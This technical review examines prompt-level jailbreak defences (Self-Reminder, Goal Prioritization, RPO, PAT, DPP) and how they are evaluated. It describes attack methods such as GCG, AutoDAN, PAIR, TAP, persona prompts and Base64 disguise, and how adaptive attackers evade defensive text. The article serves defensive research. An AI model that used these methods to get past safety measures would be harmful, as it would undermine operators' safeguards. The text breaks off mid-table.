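# Prompt-level jailbreak defences against adaptive attackers: detection, evasion and overfitting

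## What prompt-level defences are and how they are tested

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt-level defence is text that the operator, whoever runs the model for other people, adds to the model's input to resist jailbreaks. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. The text may be a safety reminder in plain English, a ranking of priorities, a few examples of refusals, or a string found by a search algorithm. The best-known search-based defences are Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) and Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP). Developers can also respond to jailbreaks by retraining the model or filtering its inputs and outputs.

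Prompt-level defences are attractive mostly because adding a sentence to the input avoids the cost of a training run. They also work when the operator rents the model through an interface and has no access to the weights. Published results tend to look very good, but many do not hold up under later attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 defences of various kinds, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 worked by changing the prompt. To understand how a defence can stop nearly every attack in one paper and fail almost completely in another, readers need to know what it does to the input and exactly what each test measured.

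### What a chat model receives

A chat window suggests a conversation, but the model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software assembles that sequence from parts. First comes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Earlier messages and answers follow, then the user's new message, with special marker tokens between the parts to show which is which. An operator who wants to defend the model can put text in the system prompt, directly around the user's message, or both. Here is a harmless case, a cooking assistant with a defensive prefix and a defensive suffix:

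| Part of the input | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator | You are the assistant of a recipe website. |
| Defensive prefix | Operator | Please answer the next question responsibly. |
| User's message | User | How long should I boil an egg? |
| Defensive suffix | Operator | Remember to keep your answer safe and honest. |

The user typed only the third row. He normally never sees the others, and he cannot delete them. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) makes this explicit in its threat model, which defines what an attacker is allowed to do. The attacker may change anything in the input except the system prompt and other system-level guardrails, the special formatting tokens, and the maximum length.

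All four rows reach the model as one input $x$. The model then produces an answer $y$ one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

A defensive prefix or suffix acts only through $x$. It makes a refusal more probable and a harmful answer less probable, but nothing else in the software enforces the refusal. The user's message is also part of $x$ and affects the same probabilities, so the defence and the attack are both text competing to influence the next token. The operator has the advantage of a fixed position that the user cannot edit, while the attacker can use whatever length the limit leaves and can choose an attack after the defence is set.

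### Handwritten defences

The simplest defence in wide use is Self-Reminder, which puts one piece of text before the user's message and another after it. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. The first text begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and asks for a responsible answer to the query that follows. The second repeats that sentence after the word "Remember". Many jailbreaks tell the model to adopt a persona or "mode" in which its usual rules supposedly do not apply. Xie, Yi and colleagues argued that if a model adopts a mode when told to, an instruction on the outermost layer can put it in a responsible mode before the user's text arrives. The name comes from psychology, where people use cues to remind themselves to behave as they intend.

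Xie and colleagues also tested the opening and closing halves of the reminder separately. Each half did worse than the pair, and the opening did better than the closing. The reminder helped least on Vicuna, which was trained without an emphasis on safety. This fits their view that a reminder can only activate values a model has already learned in training.

Self-Reminder was still a standard baseline in 2026, but papers use the name for different methods, so conflicting results about how well it works may come from testing different things. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the original wrapping. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) moves the opening into the system prompt and leaves the closing after the user's text. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) picks one of several wordings at random and puts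 all of it, including the "Remember" sentence, before the message. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, list only the closing sentence as their Self-Reminder prompt. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the name for a different defence, in which the model comments on its previous response and the comment is carried into later prompts.

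Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, had an objection to the whole idea of a reminder. Training gives a chat model two goals, to be helpful and to be safe, and a jailbreak works by setting one against the other. A reminder stresses safety but leaves open which goal wins when they conflict. Goal Prioritization therefore states the ranking: safety comes before helpfulness, so the model should refuse if an answer could do harm and answer thoroughly otherwise. Two worked examples follow, a question about getting good grades with a full answer and a jailbreak-style request with a refusal. Both examples contain a short passage of "internal thoughts", in which the model checks the request against the ranking, and then a final response. The model has to use the same form for the real query, and the operator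 can hide the thoughts from the user. (Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the same principle. That version changes the weights and so is not a prompt-level defence.)

In-Context Defense keeps the examples and drops the instruction. The operator collects some harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_k$, puts them to the aligned model without any jailbreak, and keeps the refusals $y_1, \dots, y_k$. As *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) defines it, the defended model $g$ is then the original model $f$ with those pairs in front of every query:

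$$g(x) = f([x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x])$$

In a chat format, the pairs can take the place of earlier conversation turns, so the refusals look like answers the model has already given. The same paper also presents an attack in which the examples show a model complying instead. Both methods rely on language models' tendency to continue patterns in their input.

The last handwritten method repeats the task after the untrusted text. In *Sandwich Defense*, Schulhoff gives the example of a translation tool whose prompt contains an instruction to translate into French, then the user's text, then a reminder to translate the text above into French. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends that developers use this technique and surround the untrusted text with random markers that an attacker cannot guess.

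Sandwiching, however, is a defence against prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues separate jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email to turn the system against its user. Repeating the user's task is a sensible defence against an injection because that task is legitimate. When the user's task is itself harmful, repeating it does not help, and the operator has to repeat their own rule instead. Evidence about sandwiching therefore applies to jailbreak defences only by analogy, because it concerns how well a repeated instruction counters hostile text, not how well a model recognises a harmful request.

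### The attack families

Attack families differ in what they search over and in how much of the target they need to see.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a short suffix to a harmful request and improves it by replacing individual tokens. At each step, it uses the gradient, which is computed from the model's weights, to estimate which replacements would make a harmful answer more probable, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, a 20-token suffix usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries. GCG needs the weights, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, report that its suffixes also transfer to closed models. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, can catch them.

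Liu and colleagues' version of AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable jailbreak prompts. A language model first rewrites a starting jailbreak template into a population of variants. The algorithm scores each variant by how probable it makes the desired answer, keeps the best, swaps sentences between them, replaces words with synonyms and has a language model rephrase the results. Scoring requires the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Because the prompts read like ordinary prose, a perplexity filter does not reliably catch them.

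Zhu and colleagues published a different attack, also called AutoDAN, in the same year. Theirs uses gradients, like GCG, and builds its prompt token by token. Resisting one attack does not show that a defence would resist the other, and readers need the citation to identify which one a paper used. Xiong and colleagues used the version by Liu and colleagues.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to search for jailbreak prompts. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model revises its prompt based on all the attempts so far. PAIR needs only the target's text output, and according to Peng and colleagues it often succeeds in fewer than 20 queries. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adds branching. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every remaining prompt. TAP discards off-topic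 revisions before sending the rest to the target, then keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Xiong and colleagues ran TAP with four branches, a width of five prompts and a depth of five rounds.

Attackers can write handcrafted prompts with only a chat window and no automated search. Xie and colleagues collected prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared them, and found that 57 of the 58 they kept set up a persona exempt from the usual rules. Other handcrafted prompts claim special privileges, restrict the form of the answer, or escalate over several messages. Attackers can also use a fixed disguise without any search, such as writing the request in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits.

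These differences matter when a defence is built from examples. A defensive suffix optimised on GCG strings is fitted to prompts that end in gibberish, but TAP's fluent role-play prompts don't end that way.

### Static, held-out and adaptive tests

A static test replays attack prompts made in advance, usually against the undefended model. In their non-adaptive experiments, for example, Xiong and colleagues generated attack prompts against undefended models and then fed the same prompts to each defended version. Such a test is easy to run and uses the same prompts on every defence, but those prompts were selected for success against a different target. Xie and colleagues made this selection explicit by keeping only prompts that succeeded more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. This filter ensures a high attack success rate before the defence is added, but it excludes prompts that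 rarely work on the undefended model and might work on the defended one.

A held-out test uses an attack family that played no part in building the defence. Researchers also describe attacks as "unseen" or "unforeseen" when the separation is weaker. Xie and colleagues tuned an optimised version of their reminder on 37 jailbreak prompts and ten instructions that do not occur in their test set. This is good practice, but the jailbreak prompts in both sets are handcrafted. Xiong and colleagues tested DPP on harmful requests from another benchmark. Attacks can be new in wording, request or family, but only success against a new family suggests that a defence has learned something more general than the attacks in its training set.

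In an adaptive test, the attacker targets the defended system, but the strength of the attack varies widely between papers. Xie and colleagues wrote two prompts that told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. Xiong and colleagues attached the defensive text to every candidate during the search, so that GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP selected prompts that beat the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that the attacker should also adapt the method to the defence and have a large budget. They consider running off-the-shelf GCG or TAP with little computing power a flawed evaluation. "Robust to adaptive attacks" can refer to any of these tests, so the phrase means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was able to try.

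Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. With prompt-level defences, an attacker can easily know the model's weights without knowing the defensive text, or the reverse. For example, one grey-box attacker may have downloaded the open model that an operator uses but never seen the operator's suffix, while another may have read the suffix in a published paper but have no access to the weights. The attacks available to these two are quite different.

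Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's output probabilities or only its text, and they do not use the middle category. They also assume that the attacker knows the system's design, an assumption that security research traces back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defence that works only if its wording stays secret fails that standard. An attack can be adaptive without white-box access. PAIR can adapt to a hidden suffix because the suffix affects the answers PAIR receives.

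### Benchmarks and judges

Most experiments take plain harmful requests from a few public collections and apply jailbreak attacks to them. AdvBench, released with GCG, contains about 500 short harmful instructions. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, as well as jailbreak prompts that others have produced. HarmBench has about 500 requests, some with accompanying context or images, and a standard procedure for running many attacks on many models.

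Experimenters rarely use a whole collection. Xiong and colleagues used the first 100 requests of AdvBench for most attacks and a fixed set of 50 for PAIR and TAP. Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 questions to make 1,000 tests, and Xie and colleagues combined 58 prompts with ten questions to make 580. A prompt that works for one question tends to work for many of the others, so 1,000 combinations give much less information than 1,000 separate attacks would.

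A judge then decides whether each answer is harmful. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful when it finds none. Xiong and colleagues used this kind for most of their attacks. (The rule printed in their appendix is reversed, labelling an answer as jailbroken if it contains one of the phrases.) Their longer list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "illegal", all of which can appear in a harmful answer. The judge would then count a successful attack as a refusal. It also counts an attack as successful when the model rambles or misses the point without using a listed phrase.

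A worse problem arises when the defence itself shapes the wording of replies. The DPP suffix for Mistral-7B-Instruct tells the model to begin certain replies with "I'm sorry". A keyword judge counts any such reply as a refusal, whatever comes after the apology.

Trained classifiers do better, but they are not always accurate enough to support the claims based on them. Zhang and colleagues used one with an accuracy of about 96%, which would mean about 40 errors in 1,000 tests. Their main result for ChatGPT, an attack success rate of 3.6%, corresponds to 36 successes in the same number of tests. The classifier may well be more accurate on plain refusals than on borderline answers, which would reduce the problem. Still, its errors alone could produce differences of two or three percentage points between defences.

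Xie and colleagues ran two automatic checks on every answer and settled disagreements between them by hand. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks manually, to make sure that they had beaten the defence rather than exploited a flaw in the scoring. People now often use language models as judges too, and Peng and colleagues warn of systematic biases in these models' verdicts.

### How to read an attack success rate

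The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a specified judge. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so careful evaluations also measure how well the defended model handles ordinary requests. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Goal Prioritization cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on harmless instructions, the share of its answers preferred to a reference model's, from about 81% to 34%.

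Averages over several attacks can also mislead. In that experiment, Goal Prioritization had an average ASR of 10% over six attacks, but 52% against AutoDAN. An attacker who can choose the method, as the threat model of Zhou and colleagues allows, will choose AutoDAN, so the highest ASR is closer than the mean to what the operator faces.

Small samples limit even a perfect score. Suppose that a defence stops an attack on all of 100 requests. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{100}$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% or more solves

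$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If an attack succeeds on none of 100 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 50 requests, the number Xiong and colleagues used for their PAIR and TAP figures, the limit rises to nearly 6%. The calculation assumes a random sample of requests, and the first 100 lines of a file are not a random sample. The limit also applies only to the attack the experimenters ran, at the budget they gave it.

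A rate of 2 or 3% sounds harmless until one remembers that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. The 2% could mean that two requests in a hundred always get through and the other 98 never do, in which case repeating them would leave the success rate at 2%. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, does better than he would with independent attempts, because his later prompts are better than his first. A static test cannot distinguish these cases, since it sends each prompt only once or a few times and never revises it.

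## How defensive prefixes and suffixes are built

RPO, PAT and DPP use a search program to write the defensive text. The experimenter collects harmful requests and pairs each one with a suitable refusal. The program then tries thousands of small changes to the text and keeps those that make the refusals more likely.

RPO and PAT are based on adversarial training, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the most successful defence for image classifiers. In adversarial training, the trainer alters each picture so that the classifier gets it wrong, adjusts the classifier's weights to correct the mistake, and repeats. Doing the same with a language model requires a lot of computing because each attack prompt takes so much to produce. RPO and PAT also alternate between attack and defence, but they adjust only 15 or 20 tokens of the input.

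### Robust Prompt Optimization

All of these methods start from the probability that the model gives a particular reply. The gradient-based ones use the negative logarithm of that probability as a loss. The loss is 0.69 if the reply has a probability of 50% and 4.6 if the probability is 1%, and it approaches zero as the reply becomes certain.

RPO uses two such losses. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $A(x)$ the same request after a jailbreak $A$, and $A(x) \oplus d$ the jailbroken request followed by the defensive suffix $d$. The adversarial loss concerns a harmful reply $y^{*}$, and the safe loss concerns a refusal $y'$:

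$$L_{\text{adv}}(A, x, d) = -\log P(y^{*} \mid A(x) \oplus d)$$

$$L_{\text{safe}}(A, x, d) = -\log P(y' \mid A(x) \oplus d)$$

The attacker wants a low adversarial loss and the operator wants a low safe loss. RPO puts the attacker's problem inside the operator's. With the suffix written out, which Zhou and colleagues leave implicit, the objective for requests $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is

$$\min_{d} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{\text{safe}}(A_i, x_i, d), \qquad A_i = \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{adv}}(A, x_i, d)$$

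The inner minimisation finds the jailbreak in the set $\mathcal{A}$ that makes the harmful reply most probable while the suffix is in place. The outer minimisation changes the suffix to make a refusal more probable under that jailbreak. The two losses usually, but not always, move in opposite directions. A jailbreak that makes the model ramble lowers the probability of both replies, so the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss is not always the one that makes a refusal least probable.

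In the formula, $\mathcal{A}$ contains every possible jailbreak that fits in the input, which nobody can search. Zhou and colleagues therefore approximate it with three attacks: GCG, PAIR and the most popular handcrafted template from Jailbreak Chat. They draw 25 requests at random from AdvBench, use Llama-2-7B as the model, and run 500 steps on a 20-token suffix. The search works like this:

1. Place the current suffix after each of the 25 requests.
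2. Every 50 steps, produce a fresh GCG prompt and a fresh PAIR prompt for each request with the current suffix included. Compare them with the handcrafted template, which never changes, and keep whichever has the lowest adversarial loss for that request.
3. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, use the gradient of the safe loss to shortlist the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to reduce it.
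4. Draw 64 replacements at random from the shortlists and compute the exact safe loss for each over all 25 requests.
5. Adopt the replacement with the lowest total and go on to the next step.

In the last three steps, RPO uses GCG for the opposite purpose, to find tokens that make a refusal more likely. The search takes a few hours on a single GPU.

Zhou and colleagues consider step 2 their main technical contribution. It optimises the suffix against whichever attack currently works best, which should reduce the risk of overfitting to one jailbreak. Generating new attacks takes a lot of compute, so the search does it only once every 50 steps. That gives ten rounds of selection and at most 250 selected jailbreak prompts in the whole run. Between rounds, the attacks stay fixed while the suffix changes. In each round, the automatic attacks run for only a few iterations, stopping when they break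 the suffix or reach their compute limit.

The choice of model weakens the selection further, because Llama-2-7B resists all three attacks quite well even without a defence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of the undefended model on JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests, GCG on 2% and the handcrafted template on none. The strongest of three attacks that rarely work may still be weak. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often each attack was selected. If it was nearly always GCG, training on all three would be much the same as training on GCG alone. They derive guarantees from the nested objective, which the algorithm only approximates.

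### One replacement step with numbers

The following example, with invented losses, shows how a suffix can come to favour one attack. Suppose the search uses three requests instead of 25. The first currently carries a GCG string, the second a PAIR prompt and the third the handcrafted template. The search is considering a new token for one position in the suffix.

| Token | Request with GCG | Request with PAIR | Request with handcrafted template | Total safe loss |
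|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Candidate B | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Candidate C | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 10.4 |

RPO shortlisted all three candidates using the gradient, which only estimates how each token would change the loss. A shortlisted token can be worse than the current one, as candidate C is, so the algorithm computes exact losses before choosing. It cannot do this for the whole shortlist, because 256 tokens for each of 20 positions make 5,120 possible replacements. RPO tests 64 of them in each step.

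Candidate A has the lowest total, so it enters the suffix, even though it weakens the defence against two of the three attacks. It lowers the probability of the target refusal from about 14% to 10% for both the PAIR prompt and the handcrafted template, but raises it from 0.25% to 37% for GCG. Candidate B would have helped against all three attacks, and its average refusal probability is slightly higher than A's (20% versus 19%). A still has the lower total because changes in a logarithm depend on ratios, and A multiplies the GCG probability by almost 150, while B roughly doubles the probabilities for PAIR and the template.

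Later steps can correct this for the attacks in the table. Once A is in the suffix, the PAIR and handcrafted prompts account for 4.6 of the remaining loss of 5.6, so the search can now lower the total most by choosing tokens that help against them. But if A also made the model more vulnerable to TAP, the search would not choose tokens to correct that, because TAP has no column in the table and its loss is not counted in the total.

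### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT, introduced in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the same kind of token search to build a prefix, but replaces RPO's set of attacks with one attack string that changes along with the defence. Training also includes harmless questions, because a prefix trained only to produce refusals might make the model refuse too much.

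Each training input consists of the 15-token prefix, a harmful request from AdvBench, and a 20-token attack string. The same string serves all 25 requests. The search then runs for 100 rounds, and each round updates the attack before the defence:

1. Change the attack string, using GCG's method, to make the model more likely to begin with an agreeing answer.
2. Change the prefix to make refusals of the attacked requests more probable while preserving good answers to the harmless questions.

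For the second update, Mo and colleagues combine a refusal loss with a benign loss. The refusal loss $L_{\text{def}}$ is low when the model refuses the attacked requests. The benign loss $L_{\text{bgn}}$ is low when the model gives the reference answers to harmless questions. The prefix $d$ minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$\min_{d} \; \alpha L_{\text{bgn}}(d) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{def}}(d)$$

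The search would use only jailbreaks if $\alpha$ were zero and only harmless questions if it were one. When Mo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Vicuna-7B, smaller values gave lower attack success rates and lower scores on ordinary tasks. A longer prefix also brought the attack success rate closer to zero, but too long a prefix could make ordinary answers worse.

The harmless questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into Bing. Mo and colleagues take 100 of them and use a sample in each round. To get the refusals, they give the model the 25 harmful requests without any jailbreak and record its replies. They therefore train the prefix to restore the reply the model would have given without an attack, including its wording.

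The benign loss has less influence than the formula suggests, because the algorithm as printed shortlists tokens using only the gradient of the refusal loss. The benign loss is used only to compare the shortlisted candidates. It can rule out a token that would harm ordinary answers, but a token that would improve them and do little for refusals never reaches the comparison.

PAT's attack string changes in every round, so the prefix cannot simply fit a fixed set of strings, as an RPO suffix could between selections. But the string is always GCG-style, and nothing in training resembles a role-play prompt or a persuasive argument. Zhou and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect PAT to work less well against other attacks. Mo and colleagues report that the prefix helps against these other attacks too, but the training objective gives no particular reason to expect it.

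An operator who rents a closed model cannot compute gradients on it. To protect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mo and colleagues optimised a prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, summing the gradients and losses from both, and then used it unchanged on the closed models. Models optimised together must share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, so that the search can try the same token replacement on all of them.

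### Defensive Prompt Patch

Nothing in the losses of RPO or PAT favours readable text, so the strings they produce tend to look like gibberish. Xiong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,781 for the RPO suffix, compared with 57 for their own DPP suffix and 298 for their version of Self-Reminder. DPP stays readable because it changes the text only by substituting synonyms, exchanging pieces between sentences, and having GPT-4 reword it.

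The search follows the genetic algorithm in Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, with defensive texts in place of jailbreaks. The experimenter writes a prototype, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times without changing its meaning or length. Each version $d$ then receives a score based on a harmful request $x$ with its refusal $s$, and a harmless request $b$ with its normal answer $h$:

$$S(d) = \alpha \log P(s \mid x \oplus d) + \beta \log P(h \mid b \oplus d)$$

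Higher scores are better. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on refusals, whereas in PAT it is the weight on harmless answers. The program carries over the top 10% of texts unchanged and makes new versions from the high-scoring ones. It chooses words for replacement by scoring each word based on the texts in which it appears. After 100 iterations, it passes the population on to the next pair of harmful and harmless requests, in the hope that a text that survives many pairs will work for most users.

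Xiong and colleagues trained DPP on 100 AdvBench requests with refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 100 harmless instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They call the harmful input a jailbreak query in their formulas, but the training set apparently contains only plain requests. DPP copies AutoDAN's search method but does not train against AutoDAN's prompts.

The refusal score is a weak guide on Llama-2 because the model already refuses plain AdvBench requests and the target refusals are its own. A suffix can score well simply by not interfering with those refusals. Xiong and colleagues also gave helpfulness ten times the weight of refusal on this model. The suffix they selected reads "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." and doesn't mention safety. They call it a gentle reminder, but it is at least as much a request to be helpful.

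For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has weaker safety training, they reversed the weights. The winning suffix instructs the model to begin with "I'm sorry" when a query is about "defective components", which probably began as a phrase like "harmful content" and changed over several rounds of synonym replacement. Both suffixes are fluent English, which makes them easier to inspect than RPO's, but doesn't explain why either of them stops a jailbreak. An operator who read the Llama-2 suffix without knowing its history would have no reason to think it was a security measure.

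The result also depends on the prototype. The same algorithm, run on Llama-2 from two other prototypes, produced an instruction to ignore harmful rules and a plain warning to "stay alert" and avoid harmful content. The warning is close to the closing sentence of Self-Reminder, so in that case the search seems to have stayed close to text that a person could have written.

### A suffix from a small model

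Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, reduce the cost of the search by running it on a very small model, either OpenELM with 270 million parameters or Llama-3.2 with one billion. They then use the suffix on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The training data consist of 400 AdvBench requests, each with a matching refusal that they created. Their combined loss is

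$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{def}} - \alpha \log L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

where $L_{\text{def}}$ falls as the refusal becomes more probable and $L_{\text{adv}}$ rises as the harmful reply becomes less probable. The search lowers the total by making refusals likelier and harmful replies rarer. In practice the second part matters very little. Doubling $L_{\text{adv}}$ reduces the total by only $0.01 \times \log 2$, or about 0.007. The suffix is therefore mostly a product of fitting the refusals.

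Kim and colleagues report that their suffixes reduce the attack success rate by 11% on average, meaning 11 percentage points (from about 31% to 20%) across four models and both suffixes. The choice of judge affects the measured rate more than the suffix does. For Gemma-7B without a defence, GPT-3.5 counted 56% of the answers as harmful and GPT-4 counted 18%. The tests seem to have used plain harmful requests rather than prompts from GCG or PAIR, so we can learn little about jailbreaks from the reduction.

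### What the training data leave out

The four methods differ more in their training data than in their algorithms:

| | RPO | PAT | DPP | Small-model suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in training | GCG, PAIR and one handcrafted template | One GCG-style string, updated each round | Apparently none | None |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 25 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless examples | None | 100 search questions | 100 instructions | None |
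| Model used for the search | Llama-2-7B | The protected model, or two Vicuna models for closed ones | The protected model | OpenELM-270M or Llama-3.2-1B |
| Target refusal | An aligned model's normal reply | The search model's own refusal of the plain request | Llama-2's refusal of the plain request | A refusal created for each request |
| What it cannot learn about | Attacks unlike these three; harm to ordinary answers | Fluent jailbreaks | Any jailbreak | Any jailbreak; harm to ordinary answers; how larger models react |

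All four methods take their harmful requests from AdvBench, which is entirely in English. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not cover copyright infringement or requests that depend on an accompanying text, both of which appear in HarmBench. The methods also train on single messages, so the search does not account for attackers who build up to a request over a long conversation.

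The harmless examples are search questions and everyday instructions, which rarely sound dangerous. A benign loss computed on them will penalise a prefix that spoils an answer about the weather, but not one that makes the model refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. A safety prompt is most likely to cause needless refusals on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and none of the four methods sets out to train on such questions.

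A defence may still work against attacks that were absent from its training. Zhou and colleagues think that their suffix strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse. If so, it could help against these attacks too, because the model would be using the same tendency against all of them. I find this plausible for a model like Llama-2, but it also implies that the suffix would help little where the tendency is weak.

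Even an attack that a defensive suffix was trained against can get through when the underlying model has not learned to refuse reliably. Xiong and colleagues tested the suffix that the RPO team had released for Starling-7B, a model with weaker safety training. Although RPO trains on GCG attacks, GCG prompts still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 100% without the suffix.

### The cost to ordinary use

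An operator adds the defensive text to every input, so its effect on ordinary answers matters as much as its effect on attacks. Zhou et al. and Mo et al. measure the effect on ordinary answers with two common tests, MT-Bench and MMLU. MT-Bench consists of open questions, each with a follow-up, and a language model grades the answers out of ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the table gives its scores as percentages.

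| Defence and model | MT-Bench without defence | MT-Bench with defence | MMLU without defence | MMLU with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 5.96 | 50 | 49 |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B | 6.18 | 6.05 | 46 | 46 |
| RPO, GPT-3.5 | 8.32 | 7.81 | 68 | 66 |
| RPO, GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.20 | 85 | 85 |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | 6.55 | 6.68 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | 6.75 | 6.78 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
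| PAT, GPT-3.5 | 8.39 | 8.06 | 64.6 | 60.8 |
| PAT, GPT-4 | 9.32 | 8.77 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Most of these losses are small. On the two open models, PAT raises the MT-Bench score by 0.03 and 0.13. Mo and colleagues attribute this to better coding and reasoning outweighing worse recall of facts, but I would not read much into such small gains. The two papers' scores for undefended Llama-2-7B differ by 0.57, which is more than either defence changes that model's score. The test set-up therefore matters, and comparisons are safer within a paper than between papers.

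The benign loss seems to preserve performance mainly on the model used to compute it. PAT barely reduces ordinary performance on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, where Mo and colleagues optimised a separate prefix for each. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received the prefix built on Vicuna, MMLU scores fall by 3.8 and 1.5 points. RPO has no benign loss, yet it lowers GPT-4's scores less than PAT does on both tests. A developer who includes harmless questions in the search should still measure ordinary performance on the model that will use the prefix.

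Mo and colleagues also report that PAT preserves GPT-4's usefulness far better than Self-Reminder, which lowers the model's MT-Bench score to 6.28. But the text they list as Self-Reminder matches the opening instruction of Goal Prioritization, not Xie and colleagues' reminder, so the comparison doesn't show how much the original Self-Reminder would reduce GPT-4's usefulness.

For DPP, Xiong and colleagues report the win rate on harmless instructions (Win-Rate), in per cent:

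| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 90.3 |
| RPO | 79.2 | Not tested |
| Self-Reminder | 64.8 | 88.8 |
| DPP | 83.0 | 75.1 |

On Llama-2, the DPP suffix appears to improve ordinary answers. It includes a request for a thorough response, which a judge may well rate more highly. It is also the best of three runs, and the suffixes from the other two prototypes had Win-Rates of 74.6 and 70.7, well below the undefended model's. On Mistral, where the search put most of the weight on refusals, DPP lowered the Win-Rate by 15 points and Self-Reminder by less than two.

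Average scores can hide odd behaviour in individual answers. Zhou and colleagues found that a model sometimes comments on the RPO suffix, mainly when the user's message is short. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model answered correctly but first remarked on a possible typo in the latter part of the message, where the suffix had been added. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer queries, since stronger attacks tend to make the input longer. This would prevent such comments on short questions but leave short jailbreaks undefended.

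## What the theory says about unknown attacks

Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract that both theory and experiments show RPO improves robustness to "unknown jailbreaks". The theory consists of four results, which differ in whether the requests and the attacker are the same as in training.

To state them, take a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 is a proper refusal and 0 a fully harmful answer. Let $r_\tau(x)$ be the lowest reward that an attacker $\tau$ can force from the undefended model on request $x$, and let $r_\tau(x,d)$ be the same with the suffix $d$ in place. The protection that the suffix gives on a set $X$ of $n$ requests is the average gain:

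$$\Delta_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x \in X} \left[ r_\tau(x,d) - r_\tau(x) \right]$$

If every answer scores either 0 or 1, this is the fall in the attack success rate, so a value of 0.3 means a fall of 30 percentage points. (Zhou and colleagues omit the $1/n$ from their sum, but a success rate is an average and their proof requires one.) Below, $\tau$ is the attacker used in training and $\zeta$ is an unknown one.

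| Result | Requests | Attacker | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.1 | Training requests | Known | Protection is at least zero |
| Lemma 3.2 | New requests from the same source | Known | Protection is probably close to what it was in training |
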